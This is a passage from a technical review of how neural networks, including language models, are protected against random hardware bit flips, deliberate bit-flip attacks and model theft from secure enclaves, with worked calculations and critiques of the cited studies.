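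The researchers tested six small networks that predict quantities such as house prices and the remaining life of a jet engine. They simulated strikes, a third of which flipped more than one bit, and measured how much damage could build up before the device had to reload a clean copy of the weights. When a 5% increase in prediction error was acceptable, the method allowed a median of 2.04 times as much damage as no protection, compared with 1.62 times for error correction. When a 50% increase was acceptable, the medians were 1.96 and 1.07 times.

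Error correction did better when damage was light, because most blocks then had at most one flipped bit. It also did better at the 5% level when only a tenth of the strikes flipped several bits. Range limits hardly helped these 8-bit networks, leaving 98% to 99% of the extra prediction error.

The training accounts for part of the improvement. Switching off the repairs in an already trained network showed that they removed 23% of the extra error. The full method removed 14% of the extra error compared with a network trained to tolerate faults but not to follow smooth patterns.

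The repairs take a lot of arithmetic. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, k waves and one input at a time, repairing the weights every Q runs multiplies the work by

1 + 4k/N + 4k/Q.

With N = 128, k = 32 and Q = 256, that is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Repairing the weights on every run would take 130 times the work. Ma and Bloom calculated these figures but didn't test repeated repairs at that interval. Their networks also had to be trained for the method from the start. Without any faults, this raised prediction error by a median of 0.3%, and by 11.8% in the worst case.

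A device with a well-protected copy of its weights could instead reload them twice as often, which may take less energy. The method is most useful where reloading is difficult and radiation is strong. At an airliner's altitude, 10,000 hours of flight would flip about four bits in ten million, far too few to affect even the unprotected networks.

### Where language models are vulnerable

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B. They tested the models on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, maths and programming. In each run they flipped one bit in either a computed value or a stored weight. A wrong computed value directly affects one step, while a wrong weight also affects every later step.

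A language model first reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. It then produces the first token of its answer, followed by the others one at a time. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the two tasks with the largest losses, one made up of yes-or-no questions and one of programming problems:

| When the fault occurs | Yes-or-no questions: computed value, weight | Programming: computed value, weight |
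|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83.7% | 42.4% |
| While reading the prompt | 82.8%, 82.1% | 40.2%, 38.2% |
| At the first token | 79.5%, 83.1% | 38.5%, 37.4% |
| At a later token | 83.7%, 83.7% | 42.0%, 41.9% |

The first token of a reply to a yes-or-no question is the answer, so a later fault can't change it. But a program has hundreds of tokens, and a corrupted weight stays wrong while the model writes the rest. When Huang and colleagues injected faults at different points in one maths answer, most faults had almost no effect, but those at two points lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that such sensitive points are tokens with key numbers rather than words like "the".

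These losses occur when every answer has a fault. If only one answer in a million had a fault, average accuracy would fall far too little to notice, and the concern would be the occasional undetected wrong answer.

The last three or four blocks of layers were the most sensitive, because few later steps remain to dampen an error. But the difference was small. On one set of science questions, Phi scored 85.2% without faults, 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. If faults strike all blocks equally, the last three account for only about 13% of the lost accuracy, so protecting them alone would prevent little of the loss.

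Differences within a block were larger. The most sensitive part was the layer that compresses a long list of values back to the model's usual length. A fault there in the last block reduced Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues think compression concentrates an error and expansion spreads it out. Another possible reason is that the compressed result goes directly into the signal the next block receives, while the expanded values pass through further steps first.

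The leading exponent bit was again the most dangerous. Flipping it while Phi processed the yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in other positions gave 80.5% to 92.9%. Some of those results are well above the fault-free accuracy of 84.0%, so this part of the experiment must have been noisy. Models were most robust with 8-bit integers and least robust with bfloat16, which uses more of its bits for the exponent than the standard 16-bit format.

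Errors in the cache usually did less harm than errors in the weights, but the harm varied greatly between layers. In one test, accuracy was 82.5% after faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% after faults in layer 9's. Corrupted weights did less harm in a larger Phi model that divides its weights among "experts" and uses only some of them for each token, because many faults hit weights that the model wasn't using.

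### Four remedies for language models

Huang and colleagues tried four ways of using these results. The first was to run only the sensitive compressing layers with 8-bit integers. On the yes-or-no questions, this raised Phi's accuracy after a first-token fault from 79.35% to 81.74%, but lowered its accuracy without faults from 84.00% to 82.93%. If a share q of answers has such a fault, the average accuracy is

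84.00 − 4.65q without the change, and 82.93 − 1.19q with it.

Using an 8-bit model improves reliability only if the fault rate q is above 31%. Real faults are far rarer, so the switch isn't worth making for reliability alone, although many developers use 8-bit models to save memory.

The second remedy was to add checksums only to layers that compress their input or keep it the same length. These checks recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while covering only about 31% of the matrix multiplication. The 31% is the protected layers' share of the operations, not a measured delay or the extra work that the checks add.

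The extra work depends on how the model runs. These checks are the column checks described earlier, so they repeat the whole multiplication when the model writes one token for one user. In that case, checking 31% of the matrix work could add about 31% more. The checks also miss weights that were already corrupted. Computing sums of the weights in advance, as on the microcontroller, would avoid both problems.

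The third remedy was to generate the first token twice and start again if the two results differed. The second attempt reuses the cache, so it takes much less work than reading the prompt again. The comparison caught 82.2% of the harmful faults in computed values and increased the wait for the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had damaged the cache, which led both attempts to the same wrong token. The method doesn't protect later tokens, and it requires a model that always chooses its most likely token, since random choices could differ without any fault.

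The last remedy was to put more worked examples in the prompt. With ten examples instead of none, Phi's accuracy on the science questions after a fault rose from 78.5% to 81.8%, while its accuracy without faults stayed roughly stable. However, the model has to process a longer prompt every time, and too many examples can make its answers worse.

### Which results can be compared

| Scheme | Tested on | Injected faults | Benefit | Overhead |
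|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Five image networks | Flips in weights or computed values | Best balance among five techniques | Up to 3.5% or 7.5% more running time |
| Duplicated filters and reruns | Seven 8-bit image networks | One flip in a computed value | 99.8% of harmful errors covered | 48% more operations on average |
| Selective layer-by-layer checks | Three 8-bit networks on a simulated microcontroller | One flip in a processor register | More than 99.8% of wrong labels avoided | 6% to 13% more instructions |
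| FeatherGuard | Three 32-bit image networks | Many flips in stored weights | 1.5 to 6,667 times as many flips tolerated | 0.005% more memory-controller area |
| Supervising network | Five image classifiers | One flip in a weight or bias | 91% to 95% of wrong answers detected | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters, plus reruns |
| Self-repair | Six small 8-bit networks | Bursts of flips in weights and biases | About twice as much damage tolerated | 2.5 to 3.4 times the arithmetic for single inputs |
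| Selective checksums | Three language models | One flip | 80% to 90% of lost accuracy recovered | Not timed; checks cover 31% of matrix work |
| First token generated twice | Language models | One flip in a computed value | 82% of harmful faults detected | 3.4% longer wait for the first token |

The benefits in this table can't be compared directly. The 99.8% for duplicated filters and reruns assumes that the stored weights are correct, so it isn't necessarily better than the supervising network's 91% to 95%. FeatherGuard's factor of 6,667 applies only to leaking memory, and the circuit does nothing about errors in the processor.

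Even the two percentages for language models measure different things. The checksum figure is a share of the lost accuracy, while the first-token figure is a share of the harmful faults. If faults turn ten right answers into wrong ones and, by luck, two wrong answers into right ones, there are ten harmful faults but a net loss of eight correct answers.

The overheads are also measured in different units. An extra instruction on a microcontroller nearly always takes extra time, while an extra operation on a GPU may take almost none. A small increase in parameters is a poor guide to the delay if the scheme often triggers a rerun.

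It is safer to compare methods within one experiment, such as self-repair with error correction, or the full microcontroller checks with the selective version. Even then, the ranking can depend on the type of fault. Swap ReLU6, one of the techniques in the 2025 comparison, caps values at 6. With this technique, the accuracy of the network ResNet18 fell by at most 13% when the researchers flipped single bits in the weights, but by more than 35% when they corrupted computed values in the pattern that a faulty GPU circuit would produce.

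## Selective protection when an attacker chooses the target

A stray particle hits a memory cell by chance, while an attacker looks for the cell whose corruption will do the most damage. A choice of which parts to protect can therefore work well against random faults but do little against attacks.

Suppose a network has a million stored bits, and flipping any one of 10,000 of them causes a failure. The fragile layers hold 100,000 bits, including 9,000 of the dangerous ones. The other 1,000 are scattered among the remaining 900,000 bits. Protecting the fragile layers, a tenth of the memory, cuts the chance that a random flip causes a failure from 1% to 0.1%. But an attacker who knows where the dangerous bits are, and can flip any unprotected bit, can choose one of the remaining 1,000 and still succeed every time.

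The protection helps more if the attacker can flip only certain cells, as in GPUHammer. If one cell in 1,000 is vulnerable, the vulnerable cells hold an average of ten dangerous bits before protection, so the attacker will almost certainly have a target. After protection they hold an average of one, and the chance that they hold at least one is 63%. Protection therefore makes random failures ten times rarer but reduces the attacker's chance of success by little more than a third.

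### How few chosen flips are enough

Random bit flips are often harmless even in large numbers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which 0.03% of the bits in its 8-bit weights flipped at random, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but collapsed in 26. The researchers examined some of these collapses and found single flips that could make the model collapse on their own.

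An attacker can search for such bits directly. *BitFlipScope* (2025) collects earlier results in which 13 chosen flips lowered the accuracy of the image network ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, and three lowered that of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 67.3% to zero. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one chosen flip pushed Qwen, Llama and Gemma models below the accuracy of random guessing. The flipped weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a range check would not have caught it. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping random sign bits in image networks typically has a negligible effect, but one well-chosen sign flip can disable a whole filter.

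The damage can also be hard to notice. *TFL* (2026) describes a shift from attacks that make a language model produce nonsense to attacks that leave its text fluent but make its answers wrong. An operator who watches only for garbled output would miss the second kind.

A recent attack is troubling for selective hardening because it targets parts of a network that designers usually leave unprotected. Networks with 8-bit weights still keep a few small sets of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases of image networks. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in these numbers in six image and speech networks and four language models. The accuracy of all ten models fell to the level of guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. By contrast,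 64 random flips across the whole model barely changed the median accuracy of most models. In tests on a real server, the attack brought the median accuracy of every model to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

Random fault injection can easily miss this weakness, because the 8-bit weights hold 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits in the six smaller networks and over 99.96% in the language models. Most published defences protect only the weights. Range limits do little for 8-bit networks and did not reduce the attack's success.

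The high-precision numbers take up little space, so a designer can protect them by storing two extra copies. This would add less than 0.1% to a language model's memory, and an attacker would then have to damage the same number in two of the three copies to win the majority vote.

### SANAI: hiding check bits inside the network

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects weights against both random bit flips and bit flips chosen by an attacker, without using extra memory. The system stores the check bits of an error-correcting code inside the network.

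The system first ranks the layers by fragility. It flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. It then protects layers, starting with the most fragile, until they contain a chosen share of the weights, usually 10% to 40%. For attacks on language models, it ranks layers by a gradient score instead.

Within the fragile layers, the system encodes only the top three or four bits of each 8-bit weight. With four bits encoded, no single flip in the remaining bits can change a weight by more than 8. The encoding is a BCH code, which extends Hamming's code to correct several errors. The strong version adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits to form a codeword, and corrects up to 12 errors in each codeword. A lighter version adds 32 check bits to every 96 data bits and corrects up to four.

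The check bits go into the lowest bits of weights in the robust layers, where small changes hardly matter. In the simplest version, the system compares each check bit with a bit from a secret sequence, then sets the last bit of a weight to 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For example, if both are 1, a weight of 91 becomes 90. Anyone with the key can recover the check bits, but the stored bits look random to everyone else. On CIFAR-10, hiding the check bits left accuracy the same to two decimal places when there were no errors.

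A secret key also scatters the weights among the codewords, so an attacker's flips land in them at random. With 1,000 codewords that can each correct four errors, the attacker needs about 680 flips for an even chance of putting five in at least one codeword. If each codeword covered neighbouring weights instead, five flips in one place would be enough.

A small circuit can check the weights as the processor loads them. In a simulated chip design, it added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and caused no delay. The circuit only detects errors, using a separate and weaker code, and software repairs them.

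### Why the correctable fraction matters

If each bit flips with probability p, a codeword of n bits contains np errors on average. A code that corrects up to t errors can repair a codeword with this many errors only if np ≤ t, so p can be at most t/n, the fraction of bits the code can correct.

The chance that a codeword has too many errors is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t + 1 to n,

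where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. When p is below t/n, this chance is at most e^(−2n(t/n − p)²), so it shrinks quickly as the gap widens or the codeword gets longer.

Rahaman and colleagues flipped 12% of the bits in the protected layers of ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ImageNet with different error-correcting codes. Accuracy was 77.3% with a code that corrects 12 errors in 127 bits (9.4%), 75.7% with one that corrects 20 in 255 (7.8%), and only 9.2% with one that corrects eight in 127 (6.3%).

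All three fractions are below 12%, so by this rule all three codes should have failed. Two did not fail because the test exposed only the data bits to errors.

### Why no more than about half the model fits

The robust layers can hide only so many check bits. Suppose the system protects a share ρ of the weights and encodes the top three bits of each. Every 48 data bits need 88 check bits, so each protected weight needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits. Each of the other weights can hide five. The check bits fit if

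5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ), which means ρ ≤ 5/10.5, or about 48%.

With four encoded bits per weight, each protected weight needs 7.3 check bits and the limit falls to about 41%. Beyond that limit, the system puts the remaining check bits in the low bits of the protected layers. Networks with 4-bit weights have too little spare room for the scheme to work without extra memory.

### Random errors and 500 chosen flips

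The table shows accuracy after random errors in the protected layers, with all the other layers left intact:

| Network and images | Share of weights protected | No errors | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 44% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
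| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

Without protection, ResNet-18's accuracy was down to chance level at an error rate of 8%. The abstract's claim that accuracy stays within about one percentage point at error rates up to 12% is true of some networks but clearly not of the last two. The random-error tests on language models went only up to 8%. Such extreme error rates are more likely in memory run at very low voltage than in an attack. GPUThor flipped at most about 0.004% of the bits.

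Rahaman and colleagues next used a standard attack that chooses the most damaging bit flips one at a time. On CIFAR-10, 500 such flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%, about the level of random guessing. When the light code protected 10% of the weights and neighbouring weights were grouped together, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy was still 10.1%. When the key scattered the weights, the same flips put at most three errors in any codeword and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

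The result on ImageNet was much worse. ResNet-18's accuracy was 75.4% after 100 flips and 50.6% after 250. After 500 it was only 1.5%, even though the system had repaired every protected codeword, because enough flips had hit the unprotected 90% of the network.

### Attackers who know about the protection

An attacker who knows the code can try to cause more errors in a codeword than it can correct. In the language-model version, each codeword covers 12 weights and corrects 12 errors, so the system can repair the sign bits, which are the most damaging to flip, even if the attacker flips all of them. To overload a codeword, the attacker must flip at least two bits in one of its weights.

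Rahaman and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Without errors, the model's perplexity was 17.65. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 bit flips to do as much damage as 26 did to the unprotected model. When a secret key scattered the weights, the system repaired every error in attacks of up to 1,300 flips. An attacker who also had the key raised perplexity to 1,170 with 650 flips.

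These attackers tried to break the code, but attacking weights it does not protect can be far easier. In one test, ten bit flips lowered an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on a four-option knowledge test from 71.0% to 27.0%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference, because the attacked layer was not among them. Protecting 30% included that layer, and the system repaired the damage completely.

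Rahaman and colleagues correctly call this "a coverage property, not a code failure", but the attacker succeeds either way. Their adaptive attacker flipped more than a million sign bits in this model without effect, but those bits were in a protected layer. A stronger test would let the attacker search only the unprotected layers, which held 60% of the weights. SANAI also encodes only the quantised weights, so it doesn't cover the high-precision numbers that Abumandour and colleagues attacked.

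### When errors reach the check bits

The main experiments with random errors assume that errors strike only the protected layers, so the check bits hidden elsewhere stay clean. In that case only the 48 data bits of a codeword can go wrong. If errors strike the whole memory, all 136 bits can. The formula for P gives very different failure rates for the strong code:

| Share of bits flipped | Codewords that fail with clean check bits | Codewords that fail if check bits flip too |
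|---|---|---|
| 3% | About one in a billion | 0.02% |
| 6% | 0.0003% | 7% |
| 12% | 0.35% | 84% |

For clean check bits at a 3% error rate, the paper gives a failure rate of about 0.013%, which must be a misprint because it is higher than the paper's own rate at 6%. The code is also derived from a 127-bit code, so its codewords can't really be 136 bits long. Some of the 88 stored check bits are probably padding. If only 77 of them matter, 75% of codewords would fail at a 12% error rate, which is hardly better.

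Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in their limitations section and report a test without it. When 12% of bits were also flipped in the layers that carry the check bits, ResNet-18 still reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the key scattered the check bits, and 78.8% if it did not. They conclude that the results don't depend on clean check bits.

The 89.3% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the calculation. At a 12% error rate, a codeword of 136 bits has 16.3 errors on average, and the code can correct only 12. Scattering the check bits can't lower that average, and it shouldn't help against independent random errors, because those are already scattered. In a test with the wrong key, which makes the check bits useless for every codeword, accuracy at the same error rate was 10.9%. If 84% of the codewords had failed, accuracy should have been much closer to 10.9% than to 89.3%.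 The test that gave 89.3% may have damaged fewer check bits than its description suggests, and someone should repeat it and count the failed codewords.

The language-model results also suggest that clean check bits matter. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity didn't change at a 6% error rate when all its check bits were clean. In its knowledge tests, some check bits were in the protected layers, where errors could reach them, and the model's score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%.

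The assumption matters less at low error rates, since at 3% very few codewords fail even if errors reach the check bits. It also matters less for attacks with a few hundred flips, where the main weakness is the unprotected layers.

### Shielding part of a model in an enclave

SANAI's key has to stay secret even if the attacker owns the device. Many processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that even the operating system can't read. Companies also want to use enclaves to stop people from copying the models on their phones. The harm there is theft rather than a wrong answer, but the designer still has to choose what to protect.

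Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, report that running a whole network in an enclave can make it up to 50 times slower. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) adds that running a whole state-of-the-art language model in an enclave is impractical because enclaves have too little memory. Designers therefore shield only part of the model and run the rest on the device's ordinary graphics chip.

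Partial shielding can be much faster than full shielding. If an enclave computes 30 times more slowly than the graphics chip and handles 5% of the work, the whole job takes 0.95 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 times as long as on the graphics chip alone, compared with 30 times for full shielding. This leaves out the time spent moving data between the enclave and the chip.

Zhang and colleagues tested five choices of which part of a model to shield: the last layers, the first layers, the largest weights, randomly chosen middle layers, or the simple steps between the large matrix multiplications. The fifth method also disguised the exposed weights. Their attacker copied the exposed weights, took the missing parts from a public model, and trained the result on the protected model's answers to a limited number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of examples in the original training set.

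When the enclave shielded the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy was 87.6% accurate, compared with 19.9% for a copy made without access to any weights and about 95% for the original. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, copies made from partly shielded models were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as those made without any weights, depending on the scheme. Copies made from the complete model were also 4.3 times as accurate, so some schemes offered almost no protection.

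Most private models start as public ones. The company trains a public model further on its own data, which changes weights in every layer, so the exposed layers contain much of what the company wants to hide. Shielding more layers helps, but it removes most of the saving from shielding only part of the model. To make an attacker's copies as poor as those made without access to any weights, the four schemes whose shielded portion could be adjusted had to shield 82% to 95% of the computation on average.

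### Disguising the exposed weights

Later designs disguise the weights before passing them to the graphics chip. The enclave might shuffle the columns of a weight matrix, multiply each column by a secret number or add a pattern that it can easily subtract from the result. One such design, ArrowCloak, was designed to fix a weakness in earlier disguises, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to break it.

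In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that ArrowCloak shares with two other recent designs, TSQP and LoRO. The disguises leave too much of each column's direction intact. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by 3 gives (3, 6), which points in the same direction. Shuffling the columns doesn't change their directions either. An attacker can compare these directions with those in the public model and reconstruct an accurate copy of the protected model.

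Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that also mixes the columns together. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to about the level an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. But they didn't test it against an adaptive attack, and they don't claim it is secure against every attack.

### Separating public and private weights before training

Zhang and colleagues' fix, TEESlice, keeps private information out of the exposed layers. The designer takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged and attaches small private additions called slices, which are the only parts trained on the company's data. The designer then removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original's. The enclave holds the remaining slices, and the graphics chip does the heavy computation with the public weights.

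The enclave also has to hide the data it sends out, so it adds a random mask to each number and later subtracts the mask's effect. Suppose the private number is 5, the mask is 20 and the public weight is 3. The graphics chip receives 25 and returns 75. The enclave already has the mask's contribution, 60, and subtracts it to get 15, which is 3 × 5. Each mask must be used only once. If the same mask hides 5 and then 8, the chip receives 25 and 28, and anyone watching learns that the second number is larger by 3.

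The enclave checks the results using a checksum with secret random weights. With an ordinary checksum, a dishonest device owner could add 1 to one result and subtract 1 from another without changing the total. Because the enclave multiplies each result by a secret weight before adding them up, the owner doesn't know which changes would cancel out.

TEESlice shielded about 5% of the computation on average. Attackers' copies were 1.23 times as accurate as copies made without any weights, compared with at least 3.8 times for the older schemes. The protected networks were about as accurate as the originals. On a desktop computer, the version that replaced a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 processed 64 images a second, compared with eight when the whole network ran in the enclave and 289 with no shielding. This 4.5-fold slowdown relative to an unshielded network is larger than the simple estimate, probably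 because masking and moving the data also take time.

The method needs a suitable public model and a new round of training, so a company can't apply it directly to a finished private model. It also protects only what the slices learned, so if the company modified the public model's weights before adding the slices, the exposed part would again contain private information.

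## How the protections work together and where they conflict

### A chain of detection and fallback

A fallback helps only if something triggers it, and a detector helps only if the fallback then works. Suppose dangerous errors occur once per 1,000 hours, the detector catches 99% of them, and the fallback succeeds in 90% of the cases it takes over. The system handles 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1% of the errors safely, so 10.9% of the danger remains. In general, if d is the share of errors detected and f is the fallback's success rate, the remaining share is

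1 − df.

| Errors detected | Fallback success | Remaining danger | Hours between harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 10.9% | 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10.1% | 9,900 |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% | 91,000 |

Making the detector ten times better barely reduces the risk when the fallback fails 10% of the time, but nearly halves it when the fallback fails 1% of the time.

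The designer has to measure f, the fallback's success rate, in the conditions that set off alarms. If most alarms occur in heavy rain, and the fallback brakes well on dry roads but succeeds only 70% of the time in rain, about 31% of the danger remains.

### Causes that disable the monitor too

The formula fails if the cause of an error also disables the monitor or the fallback. Let β be the share of dangerous errors with such a cause. The remaining danger is then

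β + (1 − β)(1 − df).

With 99% detection and 99% fallback success, the share of errors left unhandled is 3.0% if 1% of errors have a shared cause (β = 1%), 6.9% for β = 5% and 11.8% for β = 10%. At β = 10%, the shared-cause errors cancel the whole benefit of the better fallback.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, uses a similar β for common-cause failures. Hammerschmidt's *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* reports that the standard's general tables list β values of 1%, 5% or 10%, but that it accepts any value below 25% for identical digital circuits on one chip. In the formula above, a β of 25% would leave 26.5% of the danger. The standard gives no guidance on how independent a circuit is from a monitor on the same chip. exida, a safety consultancy, expects the next edition in late 2026 or early 2027, with a new approach to on-chip redundancy.

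A monitor and a network on the same chip usually share power, a clock and memory. The safety manual for a Texas Instruments microcontroller therefore recommends several separations, including an external watchdog, a small chip that resets the processor if it stops sending regular signals. Some separations, such as running the processor and its internal watchdog from different oscillators, take only a line of configuration.

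A network and its monitor can also share a sensor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors that mostly work directly on the network's inputs or outputs, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Training data is a less obvious shared cause of failure. If the training images contain no bright snow, the network may misread snow, and range limits derived from those images may also cut off the correct values it does produce.

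A device with a single main chip can afford some separations:

| Shared cause | Affordable separation | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Power | An external chip that checks the voltage | The battery |
| Clock | A watchdog with its own oscillator | The temperature, if it is on the same chip |
| Memory | A write-protected region for the monitor, with a checksum | The memory circuits |
| Connections inside the chip | Regular self-tests | Faults that appear between tests |
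| Sensor | A simple sensor of another type | Objects that both sensors miss |
| Training data | Limits based on physics, such as braking distance | The designer's assumptions |

A second full processor or a differently trained second network usually takes too much power or memory. Two processor cores that run the same program can share its systematic errors, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs*. Hammerschmidt notes that interference, power problems and overheating can disable even a monitor on a separate chip, though some safety assessors still insist on external watchdogs and power monitors.

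### Attack resistance against fault tolerance

Training a network to resist attacks may make it more sensitive to hardware faults. Dangarikar and Merkel tested this in August 2026 in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, using a network with three convolutional layers that reads handwritten digits. They trained it for ten rounds on normal images. For the attack-resistant version, they added five rounds of adversarial training, which mixes in images altered to fool the network. They also pruned some versions, removing the 20% to 80% of weights closest to zero and then retraining. Finally, they set randomly chosen weights to zero to imitate permanent faults.

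The adversarially trained network lost accuracy at lower fault rates than the normally trained one, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. The table shows results for adversarially trained networks, averaged over five runs. "Attacked" means the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy without faults: normal, attacked | Accuracy with 40% of remaining weights at zero: normal, attacked | Standard deviation between runs (normal images, with faults) |
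|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4%, 91.2% | 70.4%, 60.5% | 31.1 points |
| 20% | 98.4%, 92.3% | 80.9%, 71.1% | 13.8 points |
| 40% | 98.3%, 91.3% | 93.6%, 81.1% | 1.4 points |
| 60% | 98.4%, 92.3% | 89.1%, 79.0% | 7.0 points |
| 80% | 98.3%, 89.6% | 72.4%, 54.8% | 17.0 points |

Dangarikar and Merkel's runs vary too much to show whether pruning affects fault tolerance, although they conclude that it had little effect. The standard deviation is 31 points, so even the average of five runs is uncertain by about 14 points.

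The conflict between the two kinds of robustness is more plausible because an earlier study of simpler networks also found it. But the five extra rounds of training could explain part of the difference. Few devices would keep running with a fifth of their weights stuck at zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training does any harm at ordinary fault rates.

### Three ways to count faults in a pruned network

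Studies of pruning seem to contradict each other partly because they count faults differently. Dangarikar and Merkel corrupted a fixed share of the weights that remained after pruning. If 80% of a network's weights have been pruned, corrupting 40% of the rest affects only 8% of the original number.

*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) instead measures the damage per bit flip in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Pruning the network from 31 million weights to 0.32 million raised the average share of pixels changed by one flip from 4.2% to 6.2%. But the pruned network needs only about a hundredth of the memory, so it also gets about a hundredth of the flips. As a rough estimate, pruning reduces the total damage over time by more than 98%.

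Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, found that pruning the least vulnerable parts before adding protection made image networks more resilient. One protected network ran 6% faster than the unprotected original. The tests used the same flip rate per stored bit, so smaller networks received fewer flips. This is usually the right basis for accidental memory errors, but the damage per flip matters more when an attacker can choose a few flips.

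### Number formats and activation functions

A bit flip can change an integer by only a limited amount. However, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that many integer networks may multiply all the weights in a layer by one shared scale, so an error in that scale changes the whole layer.

The number format also determines how many bits need protection. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports an abrupt boundary between harmless and harmful bit positions. In the standard 16-bit format, errors in the lowest six bits are harmless, which leaves ten bits to protect. In bfloat16, only the lowest four are safe, which leaves twelve.

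For training, the best format depends on which failures matter. Tyagi and colleagues trained small language models with simulated permanent faults in 7,664 runs. These are the results for the smaller of two models:

| Format | Final quality within 1% of normal | Quality changed by more than 1% | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 16-bit | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
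| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the models that survived were closest to normal, but it had the smallest share of runs that ended well. In a data centre, a crash is often the better outcome because it alerts the operator, who can replace the GPU and restart from a saved state. In a flying drone, a crashed program may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

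Tyagi and colleagues also rank bfloat16 above the standard 16-bit format, while Huang and colleagues rank it below that format for finished language models. The rankings don't conflict, because Huang and colleagues measured accuracy after a single temporary fault and Tyagi and colleagues studied training under a recurring one.

The activation function, the step that transforms each layer's sums, involves a different trade-off. ReLU has no upper limit, so a huge wrong value passes through. A sigmoid keeps every output between 0 and 1, and a hard sigmoid approximates it with straight lines. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared all three in pruned 8-bit networks:

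| Activation function | Pixels changed by a flip, on average | Same, counting only flips with an effect | Overlap with correct areas | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.76% | 28.2% | 88.4% | 0.29 J |
| Hard sigmoid | 0.24% | 10.9% | 80.7% | 0.35 J |
| Sigmoid | 0.14% | 7.8% | 81.0% | 9.73 J |

The sigmoid took so much energy because the accelerator couldn't compute it. The hard sigmoid is practical, but it makes every image less accurate to reduce the damage from rare bit flips. It could still make sense where radiation is strong and one badly corrupted image would be disastrous.

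A model can become more robust without losing accuracy. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that injecting faults during training improved fault tolerance and did not change accuracy when no faults occurred. The method was unstable when faults hit 32-bit values, so the researchers assumed hardware would protect those.

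### Checks that can fail themselves

Every check adds code and data that can go wrong. Suppose an unprotected network produces 100 harmful errors, and a check a tenth of its size catches 80 of them. If harmful errors occur in proportion to size, the check adds 10 of its own, leaving 30 in total. A check twice as large that catches 85 errors leaves 15 + 20 = 35, so the smaller check is better. In practice, many errors in a check cause only a false alarm, so larger checks add fewer harmful errors than in this example.

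Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected faults into the added checks as well as the network. Range limits alone kept accuracy loss below 4% at high flip rates and increased running time by up to 11.4%. Duplicating the most vulnerable 15% of channels reduced the remaining loss by 17% to 38%, but increased running time by another 6.7% to 12%.

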